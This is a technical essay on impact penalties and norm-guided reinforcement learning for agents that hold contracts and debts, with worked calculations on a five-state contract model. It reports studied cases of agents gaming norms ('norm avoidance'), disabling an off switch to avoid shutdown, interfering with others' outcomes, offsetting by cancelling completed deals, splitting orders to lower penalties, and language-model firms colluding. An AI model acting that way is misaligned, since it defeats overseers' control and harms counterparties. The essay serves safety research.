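One option is to replace each contract's fluents with a single variable for its stage. With five stages, ten contracts have 9,765,625 combinations. If the contracts are interchangeable, the state can record how many are at each stage instead of the stage of each one, which reduces the number to 1,001. But a forty-chair order and a ten-year lease are not interchangeable, and a count would not show which of them was overdue.

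Another option is to plan for each contract separately and add up the results. This works as long as the contracts don't draw on the same limited resources. A company with 10,000 euros in the bank can pay either of two 8,000-euro debts but not both, and planning for each debt separately would count the same money twice.

A third approach is to leave out details that no norm refers to. Tomic and colleagues did this for a robot in a shop with 13 items on sale. They fully described only the things the norms mentioned, which reduced the robot's inputs from 162 numbers to 39. With all 162, the robot learned to shop properly in only one of ten training runs, but with 39 it succeeded in almost all of them. The compressed version also carried over to other goods. When the researchers changed the item to buy from a battery to a drill, the robot bought the drill without retraining.

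Leaving the wrong detail out of an agent's state can prevent it from acting on a norm. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, trained agents to play a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts earned points but was forbidden. Neufeld then added a permission to eat blue ghosts, while orange ones remained forbidden. In the larger of two mazes, the agent's inputs counted nearby ghosts but didn't include their colour, so it kept avoiding both kinds and ate only 0.018 blue ghosts per game. With separate inputs for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. A state that counts emails without distinguishing requests from acceptances has the same flaw as the original inputs. A designer who compresses the institutional state should therefore repeat the paired-history test afterwards.

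### A five-state model of one contract

Penalties are easier to compare on a model small enough to work through by hand. The invented model below covers a single purchase.

| State | Meaning | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| N | No contract | Sign: go to O. Wait: stay in N. |
| O | Payment owed | Pay: go to D. Wait: go to V. Ask for release: go to R with probability 0.5, otherwise to V. |
| D | Paid | Nothing (final) |
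| R | Released by the supplier | Nothing (final) |
| V | Overdue | Nothing (final) |

The agent has exactly one step to deal with the debt, so O doesn't need a countdown. If it uses that step to ask for a release and the supplier refuses, the deadline has passed. The ordinary state s stays fixed, so only i varies. The model also assumes that the chairs arrive as soon as the agent signs and that the offer never lapses.

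Making V final is harsher than the earlier rules for the chairs, which still let a late payer settle the debt and the fee. It simplifies the arithmetic, but the model then cannot represent an agent that repairs its own breach.

The model needs separate states for N, D and R, even though the company owes nothing in any of them. The agent can still sign in N but not in D or R, so a merged state would not be Markov. It would also not show whether the supplier had been paid.

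### Agents that learn to comply

Researchers have already connected norms to reinforcement learning, but their aim was to make agents comply. Their systems differ mainly in how violations affect the agent's choice of action.

Tomic and colleagues turned norms into rewards. After each step, a program classified every norm as fulfilled, violated or neutral. In the simplest version, the robot received a reward of 1 once it had fulfilled all the norms, and lost a tiny amount for each step. This was enough in a shop with three items. For a harder task, in which the robot also had to leave by the door after paying, they gave it part of the reward each time it fulfilled a norm and stopped these partial rewards after any violation. Learning improved, although some runs that used the full set of inputs had still not found a nearly optimal policy after four million steps.

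They also reused the shop's norms in a simulated factory, where "getting the goods" meant lifting a box from a conveyor belt and "paying" meant leaving it at a disposal hatch. A policy trained in the shop completed this task in most episodes, while one trained from scratch in the factory achieved nothing significant in four million steps. This is encouraging for office agents because it suggests that an agent could learn about contracts in general and apply that knowledge to both chairs and desks.

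Rewarding a purchasing agent for each duty it fulfils would be risky, because it could sign contracts just to have more duties to fulfil.

Neufeld's method only penalises violations. Before each penalty, a theorem prover checks whether the action is forbidden in the current state, and it can use a chain of counts-as rules to do so. In one set of tests, Pac-Man had a duty to be benevolent. Eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person, and eating a person counted as not being benevolent. The agent learned separate estimates of its future score and its future violations.

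Because violations have their own estimate, the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as compliant. Neufeld proves this in a few lines. If V_p is the expected total of penalties of size p under some policy, then

V_p = (p/q) · V_q

for any other size q. Changing the size multiplies every policy's total by the same positive number, so the policies with the fewest expected violations stay the same. The weight β on an impact penalty is different, because it trades change against task reward. One of Neufeld's two versions avoids a trade-off of this kind by ranking violations above the score. The other adds the two estimates together, so the designer still has to find a suitable weight.

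Neufeld tested the agents on 1,000 games in a small maze with one ghost, with and without a supervisor that blocked forbidden moves during play. Both versions of the method produced the same results.

| Agent | Supervisor | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Norm-guided learning | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Ordinary learning | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
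| Norm-guided learning | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The supervisor stopped the ordinary agent from eating ghosts but made it much worse at the game, because it had never learned to plan around the rule. Neufeld compares this to a car that has to turn back because it detects that a road is private only when it reaches the property. Combining training with blocking worked best.

The method has trouble with duties that arise from a breach. Suppose the company ought to pay today or, failing that, to warn the supplier today. The duty to pay forbids every other action today, so sending the warning gets the same penalty as doing nothing. The theorem prover also derives institutional facts afresh from the current state, so it would have no record of a contract unless the designer had already put one in that state.

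Alcaraz builds on Neufeld's approach. The taxi first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest reward. During training, a program weighs arguments from the taxi company and the police about whether an exception applies. Alcaraz also adds a small part of the institutional state to the agent's state. Each norm can have a label that forces it on, forces it off or leaves the decision to the program, so a person can change a norm's status after training. With three norms, these labels multiply the number of states by up to 27. In a test where the speed limit was sometimes forced on at random, the taxi learned to obey it.

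In another test, a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and late taxis were exempt from the speed limit. Once waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, the taxi waited until evening to collect its passenger and then drove fast, which its designer had not intended. It got the best possible score, 140.5, with no violations. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and gives a similar example of a tram that may speed only when it is behind schedule, so it lingers at a stop to pick up more passengers.

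Alcaraz tested three remedies on six small, hand-built decision problems. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one problem, while the remedies produced correct behaviour in four, five and all six. The two more successful remedies require the designer to label the agent's goals, which would be harder in an office than in a diagram with a few states. An impact penalty might also discourage the tram from delaying, because the delay itself removes a prohibition. It would probably have little effect on the taxi, because the taxi does not influence when evening comes.

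Makarova and Abbas treat the norm as a constraint. Their algorithm starts with a policy that meets a condition such as "reach the goal without entering a hazard, with probability at least 0.85". It then goes through the states one by one and switches to an action with a higher reward only if the probability of meeting the condition stays high enough. In the five-state model, requiring the agent to avoid V with probability at least 0.9 would rule out both waiting and asking for a release once it had signed, so the agent would have to pay.

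They prove that the algorithm reaches a policy that no single change of action can improve, but a better policy may still exist. In a six-state robot test with the hazard condition, they added random exploration to help the algorithm move past such policies. At the best setting, it found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs. That is a low success rate for such a small problem, and a joint state with several contracts would be much larger.

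None of these scores measures impact. In the five-state model, only V is a violation, so an agent that never signs and an agent that signs and pays both have clean records, although the second has spent 8,000 euros of the company's money. An agent that obtains a release also ends without a violation, but the supplier has lost its claim to 8,000 euros. A method that rewards fulfilled duties would score signing and paying above never signing. An impact penalty has to distinguish these outcomes, so it needs a baseline and a deviation measure, which the compliance systems lack.

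### Keeping the record outside the agents

The institutional state can be stored outside the agent. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) kept it in a separate program that supervised language models in a simulated market. The models ran competing firms and repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce. In earlier work, such firms had divided the market between them without being told to collude.

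The rules took the form of a governance graph, a public document that lists the legal states a firm can be in, the transitions between them, the sanctions, and the ways back to good standing. A component called the Oracle turned public market results into cases with evidence. Another, the Controller, applied only the transitions declared in the graph and recorded them in a log that nobody could rewrite. Neither component directly changed the firms' production decisions. A companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), presents this as a general approach in which the surroundings make compliance the agent's best option, whatever its internal goals.

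The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each across six combinations of models. Half the runs with no governance ended in severe collusion, compared with 5.6% under the governance graph. The average score on the study's collusion scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8. A ban on collusion written into the models' prompts produced no reliable improvement. The institution's rules therefore had a large effect only when a program tracked each firm's status and attached consequences to it.

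With an external record, a purchasing agent could not lower its own penalty by editing the log, and several agents working for the same company could share one account of what the company owes. The log would supply the current i, and the published graph would supply the update U that the agent needs to predict the next i. But the supervising program in the experiment reacted only after the firms had acted, which is too late for an impact penalty. The study also measured how far the firms had divided the market, not how much any one firm had changed its own or others' rights and duties.

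## Measuring how far the institutional state has moved

Once a contract is part of the agent's state, a designer can calculate how far signing, paying or defaulting moves that state. The calculations here compare every state of the five-state contract model with "no contract". Using the same baseline throughout keeps the effects of the deviation measure separate from those of the baseline. The prices and probabilities are invented.

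### Relative reachability on one contract

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵀ]

Here π is a policy, T is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Without discounting (γ = 1), R(x; y) is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. For example, an agent with no contract can reach "released" with probability 0.5, by signing and then asking the supplier for a release.

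| From | No contract | Payment owed | Paid | Released | Overdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Payment owed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Paid | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Released | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overdue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability, compared with the baseline s′, over all states x in the set S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

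After signing, the agent can no longer return to "no contract", but it can reach the other four states as easily as before, so the deviation is 1/5 = 0.2. After paying, it can no longer reach "no contract", "payment owed" or "overdue", and its chance of reaching "released" has fallen by 0.5, so the deviation is 3.5/5 = 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.7 for "overdue" and 0.8 for "released".

The measure penalises irreversible steps, as its designers intended, but gives a kept promise and a broken one the same score. If the agent owes 8,000 euros and has to choose between paying and waiting, the penalty is the same either way for every weight β. The choice then depends on the task reward, and if that reward counts money, the agent won't pay. Discounting doesn't help, because "paid" and "overdue" are both two steps from "no contract" and the agent can't leave either. With γ = 0.9, each scores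 about 0.62.

The score for release is even odder, because the agent is penalized more when a supplier releases it from an obligation than when it breaches one. Defaulting removes only a 50% chance of being released, whereas being released removes an option to default that the agent could have taken with certainty.

Simpler measures do worse. Unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′), gives all four later states the maximum score of 1, because none leads back to "no contract". Krakovna and colleagues tested unreachability in a small world where an agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or to a place from which the agent could push it back. The agent using unreachability chose the corner with every baseline, while agents using relative reachability or attainable utility almost always avoided it.

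The problem arises partly because every contract in the model ends in a state the agent can't leave. If a supplier who has been paid will take another order, "paid" leads back to "no contract". An agent that has paid can then reach every state it could reach before, so its deviation is 0. "Overdue" still scores 0.7, so the measure now distinguishes keeping the promise from breaking it.

However, the breach scores badly only because the company itself loses a trading partner. If the supplier kept taking orders from late payers, the breach would also score 0. Signing scores 0 in this version because the agent can pay and start again. The model has no bank balance, so spending the 8,000 euros doesn't affect the penalty.

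### When release leaves no trace

Suppose instead that the designer deletes a commitment once the supplier has released the company from it. "Released" then becomes the same state as "no contract", leaving four states. Merging them is accurate only if the supplier would offer the same deal again. From "payment owed", the agent can get back to "no contract" with probability 0.5, so signing produces a deviation of (1 − 0.5)/4 = 0.125. A successful request for release brings the deviation to zero, while reaching "paid" or "overdue" raises it to 0.75.

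The events are the same as before, but release has gone from the most heavily penalised ending to one with no penalty. In the five-state version, asking for a release has an expected deviation of 0.75, slightly more than the 0.7 for paying. After the merger, asking has an expected deviation of 0.375, half that of paying, so the penalty now pushes the agent to ask for a release and risk a default.

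A zero is reasonable if the agent ordered the wrong chairs and the supplier agreed to cancel the order before sending them. But in this model the chairs have already arrived, and the supplier has given up 8,000 euros. How long the model keeps records of ended commitments can therefore determine whether the agent tries to pay its debts.

### Attainable utility and its units

Attainable utility replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, the agent estimates the most reward it could still collect after an action a, written Qᵢ(s, a), and after doing nothing, written Qᵢ(s, ∅). Turner and colleagues add up the absolute differences and divide by the total for doing nothing:

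Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

For round numbers, suppose the agent is considering a pallet of 100 folding chairs for 10,000 euros. The designer has chosen three auxiliary values.

| Best the agent could still achieve | Without signing | After signing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's free budget (thousands of euros) | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Access to the chairs (yes = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Supplier's unsold stock (pallets) | 10 | 9 | 1 |

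The penalty is 11/61, or about 0.18. If the designer counts the stock in chairs instead of pallets, it falls from 1,000 to 900, and the penalty for the same purchase becomes 110/1,051, or about 0.10.

Turner and colleagues introduced the division because the absolute size of a reward function is arbitrary. The division corrects for this when all the values grow by the same factor, but not when only one does. The formula is a weighted average of the proportional changes, here 20%, 0% and 10%, with each change weighted by the size of the corresponding value if the agent does not sign. Whoever chooses the units therefore also chooses the weights, probably without noticing. The problem hardly arose in their experiments, where they drew every auxiliary reward at random from the same range, between 0 and 1.

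Dividing each change by its own starting value before averaging makes the units irrelevant and gives 0.10 either way. But a supplier that loses its only pallet would then count as losing 100% of its stock, and the formula is undefined for a value that starts at zero. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* omits the division because its method adjusts the overall weight during use. That adjustment can correct the size of the whole penalty but not the relative weights of stock and budget.

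The word "free" in the first row also matters, because the budget has to exclude money that the company owes. Attainable utility assumes that the agent does whatever maximises the auxiliary reward, and the best way to maximise cash after signing is to keep the chairs and not pay. If the designer had used cash in the bank, the value would have stayed at 50, and signing would have seemed to cost the company nothing.

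Even with that definition, the three values are 40, 1 and 9 after payment and also after default. The designer can distinguish the two outcomes by adding a fourth value, the money the supplier receives for the pallet.

| State | Free budget | Access | Stock | Supplier's receipts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Paid | 40 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 11/71 ≈ 0.15 |
| Released | 50 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 11/71 ≈ 0.15 |
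| Overdue | 40 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 21/71 ≈ 0.30 |

The receipts start at 10 because an agent with no contract could still sign one and pay. Payment moves 10,000 euros from the company to the supplier, and a release leaves the money with the company, so each counts as one loss. A default counts as two because the company still owes the money and the supplier still doesn't have it. This ranking is sensible, but the designer got it by deciding in advance that the supplier's receipts matter.

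### Weighting the states

Relative reachability can produce a similar ranking if the designer chooses the weights instead of keeping them equal. Suppose "paid" and "released" each get a weight of 0.4, "no contract" and "payment owed" each get 0.1, and "overdue" gets 0 because losing the ability to default doesn't matter. Signing then scores 0.1, paying 0.4, release 0.6 and default 0.8.

Lindner and colleagues object that such choices bring back the problem impact penalties were supposed to avoid. If someone has to assign a value to everything the agent might affect before the penalty works, they can get those values wrong just as they can get the task reward wrong.

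The objection is serious for a robot in a house but somewhat weaker for contracts. An institution's rules already classify some events as violations and others as fulfilment, so a designer can weight a few types of ending instead of every state. The designer would still have to guess the weights, because the rules don't specify how much worse a default is than a release, or how a late payment compares with a lost permission.

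### Counting what other parties lose

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, look beyond the agent's own options and reward it for the prospects of whoever acts after it. When the agent finishes in state s′, its reward is

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

where r₁ is its own reward and each V is a possible value function for the others, with probability P(V). The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ determine how much the agent's own reward and the others' prospects count.

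In one of the small grid-world tests of the idea, two agents acting at the same time shared the only key to a factory. With α₁ fixed at 1 and α₂ below about 0.011, the first agent left with the key, scoring −24 while the other scored −123. Above that value, it returned the key, which lowered its own score by 1 point and raised the other agent's by 90. Once α₂ exceeded 1, the first agent let the other use the key first.

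Returning the key is an easy case because a tiny sacrifice brings a large benefit, but paying a debt is harder. Suppose the pallet cost the supplier 6,000 euros, so that it gains 4,000 if the company pays and loses 6,000 if it doesn't. Paying costs the company 10,000 and improves the supplier's position by the same amount. With α₁ = 1 and no discounting, the agent pays only if α₂ is greater than 1, that is, if it gives the supplier's interests more weight than its own company's.

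Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also propose a version that gives no credit for making others better off than they were at the start. In that version, the supplier's profit doesn't count, and α₂ has to exceed 1.67 to prevent a default. An agent that weighed both parties equally would therefore default. This suggests that concern for other people's welfare can't replace a record of what the agent owes them.

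A value function based on money also fails to distinguish default from release, since the supplier loses 6,000 euros in both cases. The institutional record does distinguish them, because it shows that the supplier agreed to the release.

The record also helps because each commitment identifies the creditor whose prospects the agent should consider. It doesn't include the value functions, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain realistic ones. They also point out that different parties' rewards may be on very different scales, so a loss of 6,000 euros might ruin a workshop but hardly affect a wholesaler. An agent that expects a bad score for others at the end may even have a reason to avoid finishing, for instance by keeping a dispute open.

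A recent test with language models gives some idea of how much such a penalty reduces helpfulness. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could grant each other favours, some of which would harm an absent team. Penalising that harm reduced its rate among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the agents asking for help succeeded less often by the same margin.

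### Preserving future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the observation that side effects matter partly because somebody may want the agent to do something else later. They give the agent an extra reward proportional to

Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do that task from its current state. Each task consists of reaching a particular goal state. To keep the agent from protecting options that would have disappeared anyway, they also run an imaginary reference agent that follows the baseline policy. If the real agent is n steps from a goal and the reference agent is n′ steps away, the value in a deterministic world is

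min(γⁿ, γⁿ′)

They show that this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. When every goal is equally likely, as in their setup, "paid" and "overdue" therefore still tie.

The formulation makes the weights easier to choose. Few people could say how much the reachability of a state is worth, but a purchasing department can estimate from last year's orders how often it will want to buy on credit. If a default ends the company's credit, many of those tasks become harder, and the agent loses reward in proportion. However, a rarely used right, such as a warranty claim that the company makes once in ten years, would hardly affect the total, even if losing that right would be very expensive. The tasks are also the company's own, so the supplier's losses count only when they affect future business.

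### Grading by the cost of undoing

Undiscounted reachability doesn't distinguish between cancelling the chairs for a fee of 50 euros and cancelling them for 5,000, because it only measures whether cancelling is possible. Discounting also accounts for the number of steps, but not the fee, a gap that Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper.

In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) ask whether an agent can undo an action within a given budget. They distinguish the lowest cost of a route back that might work from the worst-case cost of one that is guaranteed to work. In their shopping example, every action costs 1 except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. The agent can always undo adding an item to the cart for 1. Undoing a shipped order means returning the item, searching for it again and putting it back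 in the cart, for a total of 12. But the item may sell out just as the agent adds it, which forces another search, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit. They suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking an action that it can't undo at an acceptable worst-case cost.

Signing belongs in that group. In the merged four-state model, a single request may undo it, but the supplier can refuse, and then the signing cannot be undone.

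*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for (such as a booking it can cancel for a fee), and those that are irreversible. *POLAR* (2026) gives a tool call its full weight w if the call has an exact inverse, w · (1 − loss) if the agent can only compensate for it, and 0 if it has an external side effect. If every email counted as an external side effect, an email requesting a quote and one accepting an offer would both score 0.

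Labelling whole tools is therefore too coarse. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a registry of 536 tools with rules that also depend on the arguments of each call. In recorded runs, 29 attacks could be traced to a specific action. The guard held back that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule based only on whether a tool reads or writes. The guard needed nine additional approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. Experiments with files and databases showed that recovery depends on what the system saved beforehand and what has changed since, so a label fixed in advance can become wrong.

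These grades are useful before the agent signs, but afterwards they can create bad incentives. Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as an example of an irreversible action, while a missed payment deadline is fairly easy to repair under the original rules for the chairs, because the company can pay late with a 100-euro fee. An agent that preferred reversible actions would therefore put off paying. The designer could exempt actions that fulfil an existing duty, but that again requires a record of the duties.

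### Losses only, or gains as well

Relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility counts both gains and losses. Either measure can use the other's rule, since Krakovna and colleagues treat this choice as separate from the rest of the formula.

Turner and colleagues defend penalising an agent for becoming more capable with the example of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down. Avoiding shutdown increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues found this in a test with an off switch. When the baseline was the agent having done nothing, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for all changes left it alone.

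A penalty that counts only losses misses increases in an agent's institutional powers. If the agent persuades a manager to raise its spending limit from 10,000 to 100,000 euros, a losses-only penalty is zero, but a penalty on all changes would count a gain of 90,000 euros.

Even that penalty can fail if the agent could raise its own spending limit at any time. Its attainable spending would then already be close to 100,000, so raising the limit would change it little. Turner and colleagues describe this effect for the off switch. If the agent could still disable the switch one step later, disabling it now adds only 1 to the penalty instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their usual discount factor of γ = 0.996. Calculating the penalty as if the agent does nothing after the current step restores the larger figure.

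Counting gains also has a drawback. If the agent negotiates a discount or a longer warranty, the company's position improves and the penalty rises. If the AI system in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would give it a reason not to use it. A sensible penalty for a purchasing system would count all changes in the agent's own powers but only losses elsewhere. The record already shows who holds each power, but the standard formula would need a small change because it treats every source of value the same way.

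### Splitting one commitment into many

A penalty that rises faster than the debt, as suggested for the ruinous guarantee, gives the agent a reason to divide its purchases. Suppose the penalty is the square of the debt in thousands of euros, and the program calculates it separately for each contract. One contract for 8,000 euros adds 64 points, but eight contracts for 1,000 euros add 1 point each, or 8 in total. If the program ignores debts below 5,000 euros, the eight contracts add no points.

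A theorem from insurance research shows how to remove this incentive. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging a toll before each agent action that has outside effects. Let E be the total exposure so far, such as the debt the agent has taken on, and let Φ be a function that never decreases as E grows, with Φ(0) = 0. An action that adds ΔE to the exposure costs

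Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

The tolls for a series of actions add up to Φ(final exposure) − Φ(initial exposure), because every intermediate term cancels. With Φ(E) = E², the tolls for the eight small contracts are now 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 points. They add up to 64, the same as the toll for the unsplit order.

The result holds inside a fixed "underwriting boundary", for example one company's purchases of one kind in one currency over a rolling period. Chen attaches two conditions:

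- **The exposure is observable.** The program can measure it, attribute it to the boundary and update it before pricing the next action.
- **The exposure is sufficient.** Future losses depend on past actions inside the boundary only through E and some outside facts, which the agent cannot reset by splitting an action, opening a new session, relabelling it or using another agent.

The second condition could easily fail for the chairs. Eight contracts can lead to eight late fees of 100 euros instead of one, so the possible loss depends on the number of contracts as well as the total debt. The designer could include the number of contracts as one of the components of Chen's exposure. Splitting the order would then have a higher measured impact than placing a single order, as it should.

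The theorem doesn't cover purchases that cross the boundary. If the agent places half the order through a sister company with its own exposure record, the two tolls are 16 points each, for a total of 32 instead of 64. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, extends the result to this case, provided that the contract combines everything under common control and calculates the toll on the total. The toll for the two companies together would then be 64 points. To calculate an impact penalty this way, the program would need information that the two companies are under common control, which neither company's list of debts contains.

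## Comparing with the starting state or with inaction

The last calculations all compared the purchase with "no contract". In the five-state model, that is both the starting state and the state that would result if the agent never acted, because nobody else can sign anything. In a real office, colleagues sign their own contracts and deadlines pass, so the three standard baselines give different results.

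### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines in small grid worlds, averaging each result over 20 random seeds. They scaled performance from 0, for the behaviour they wanted to avoid, to 1, for the behaviour they wanted.

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. The agent can knock the dish off the belt on its way without losing any time. In the vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the box world, the agent has to push a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner. The table shows what agents did under relative reachability and attainable utility.

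| World | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Took the dish from the customer | Left the dish alone | Left the dish alone |
| Vase | Saved the vase | In most versions, saved the vase and then put it back on the belt | Saved the vase |
| Box | Avoided the corner | Avoided the corner | Avoided the corner |

The box stays where it is unless the agent pushes it, so we can learn little about baselines from the box world. In the sushi and vase worlds, the penalty itself caused the bad behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, and a penalty with the wrong baseline reduced both scores to 0.

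### Stopping other people's contracts

The starting state in the sushi world contained the dish, so the agent could never have returned to that state if the customer had eaten it. The agent kept its penalty down by taking the dish before the customer could eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference.

Suppose a colleague is about to sign a lease on a storeroom and will email the signed copy through a mailbox that the purchasing agent manages. A model of the lease needs only two states, "unsigned" and "signed". If the lease goes through, the agent can no longer reach "unsigned", and its deviation from the starting state is 0.5. If the agent files the email as spam, the deviation is 0. The same penalty would give an agent that runs a registry office's calendar a reason to lose a couple's booking, since people who marry can divorce but can't go back to never having married.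 An agent that sends out a council's agendas would have a reason to delay a vote.

Institutional states also change when nobody does anything. If a two-year lease is due to expire, an agent whose impact is measured against the starting state has a reason to renew it, even if the company no longer wants the building.

In their later paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues give designers a test for interference. The designer sets the task reward to zero, leaving only the side-effects term, and checks whether any course of action scores better than the baseline policy. If one does, the agent has a reason to interfere. They apply the test to an agent that receives the future-task reward without the reference agent. In a world with two states, the first permanently changes into the second unless the agent prevents it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has a reason to prevent the change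 unless future tasks that need the second state are at least a hundred times as likely as those that need the first. If the change were a marriage, this condition would rarely hold, so the agent would usually have a reason to prevent it. In the sushi world, this agent interfered in every episode. Adding the reference agent stopped the interference completely, and they prove that the remedy works in any deterministic world.

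### Cancelling a deal after collecting the reward

An inaction baseline doesn't penalize the agent for other people's leases and weddings, because they would have happened anyway, but it does penalize the agent for its own successes. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a vase standing safely on the floor counts as a deviation, and the agent receives a penalty for it at every step. Once the agent has collected its 50 points, it does best by putting the vase back where it will break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

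A purchasing agent that earns its reward when the supplier confirms the order is in the same position. If it had done nothing, there would be no order, so it has a reason to cancel once the confirmation arrives.

One version of relative reachability avoided this in the vase world. It ignored gains in reachability and the time needed to return to a state, so the agent incurred no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, which it could reverse, and had nothing to offset. This version would still fail with contracts, because the chance to reverse them usually expires. Suppose the company can cancel the chairs free of charge for fourteen days, and the record drops cancelled orders. For the first thirteen days, the agent can still return to "no contract", so the penalty is zero. If it lets the fourteenth day pass, it loses that state permanently. To avoid the resulting penalty, it cancels on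 the last day and leaves the company without chairs.

Some offsetting is desirable, though. For example, if the agent gives a delivery driver a code for the warehouse gate, it ought to withdraw the code once the chairs are inside. An inaction baseline rewards this because the driver would have no code without the agent. But Naiff and Goel point out that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that rely on it. A contractor who has had access to a file store for two years, for instance, may have built a service that depends on it.

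Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward, so that the agent earns it in every state where the task is complete. The purchasing agent would then earn points for each day the company had its chairs, and would lose them by cancelling. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other side effects of those states, that many tasks have no moment of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. All three objections apply to an agent that buys supplies all year.

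Their own proposal is to draw a causal graph and forbid offsetting only for consequences of reaching the goal. This needs a causal model of the environment, which is hard to get for a kitchen. For contracts, the institution's rules supply part of one. The company's duty to pay follows from makeContract but the driver's gate code doesn't, so a program could mark the code to be undone and the contract to be kept. The program would still need to know that making the contract was the goal.

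### Paying on the due date

The stepwise baseline did well in all of these worlds, and researchers still choose it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it partly because it "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty". This property is bad when a debt falls due, because an agent that does nothing fails to pay and is not penalized.

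Suppose the agent has signed and is in state O, with one step left before the deadline. If it does nothing, the debt becomes overdue, so V is the baseline for any action it takes on that step.

| Action | Resulting state | Penalty, compared with V |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | D | 0.2 |
| Ask for a release | R or V, with equal probability | 0.1 on average |
| Do nothing | V | 0 |

An agent that pays its debt can no longer reach the "overdue" state, whereas an agent that did nothing would already be in it. Losing one state out of five gives 1/5 = 0.2, which a β of 10 scales to a penalty of 2 points. The agent therefore loses 2 points and the money if it pays, and no points if it defaults.

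The unequal weights from the previous calculations help only a little. The ability to default has zero weight, so paying scores 0, but defaulting still scores 0 too. The penalty therefore does not favor either choice, and an agent whose task reward counts money will keep the money.

Inaction rollouts look like the natural repair, because they count delayed effects when the agent acts. For each source of value x, Krakovna and colleagues replace the value of a single state with a weighted average over the rollout:

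(1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ · Vₓ(state after k steps)

With γ = 0.9, the first state has a weight of 0.1 and all the later ones together have 0.9. After signing, the rollout is O for one step and V from then on. Without signing, it is N throughout. Compared with N, O has a deviation of 0.2 and V has 0.7, so the penalty for signing is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.65

Without rollouts, the penalty for making the promise would be 0.2. With them, the agent receives a substantial penalty, calculated as if the agent were certain to break the promise. The penalties on the due date don't change, because both rollouts start from final states, so paying still scores 0.2 and defaulting 0. Over the whole purchase, an agent that keeps its promise accumulates a penalty of 0.85, and one that breaks it accumulates 0.65.

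Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the same fault with an agent that opens the front door of a house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the rollout penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. They therefore recommend running the baseline policy from the beginning of the episode.

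That works for the door because closing it brings the house back to the baseline, but paying a debt doesn't bring back "no contract". "Paid" and "overdue" both score 0.7 when measured from the starting state, so the recommended baseline removes the penalty on paying but gives the agent no reason to pay.

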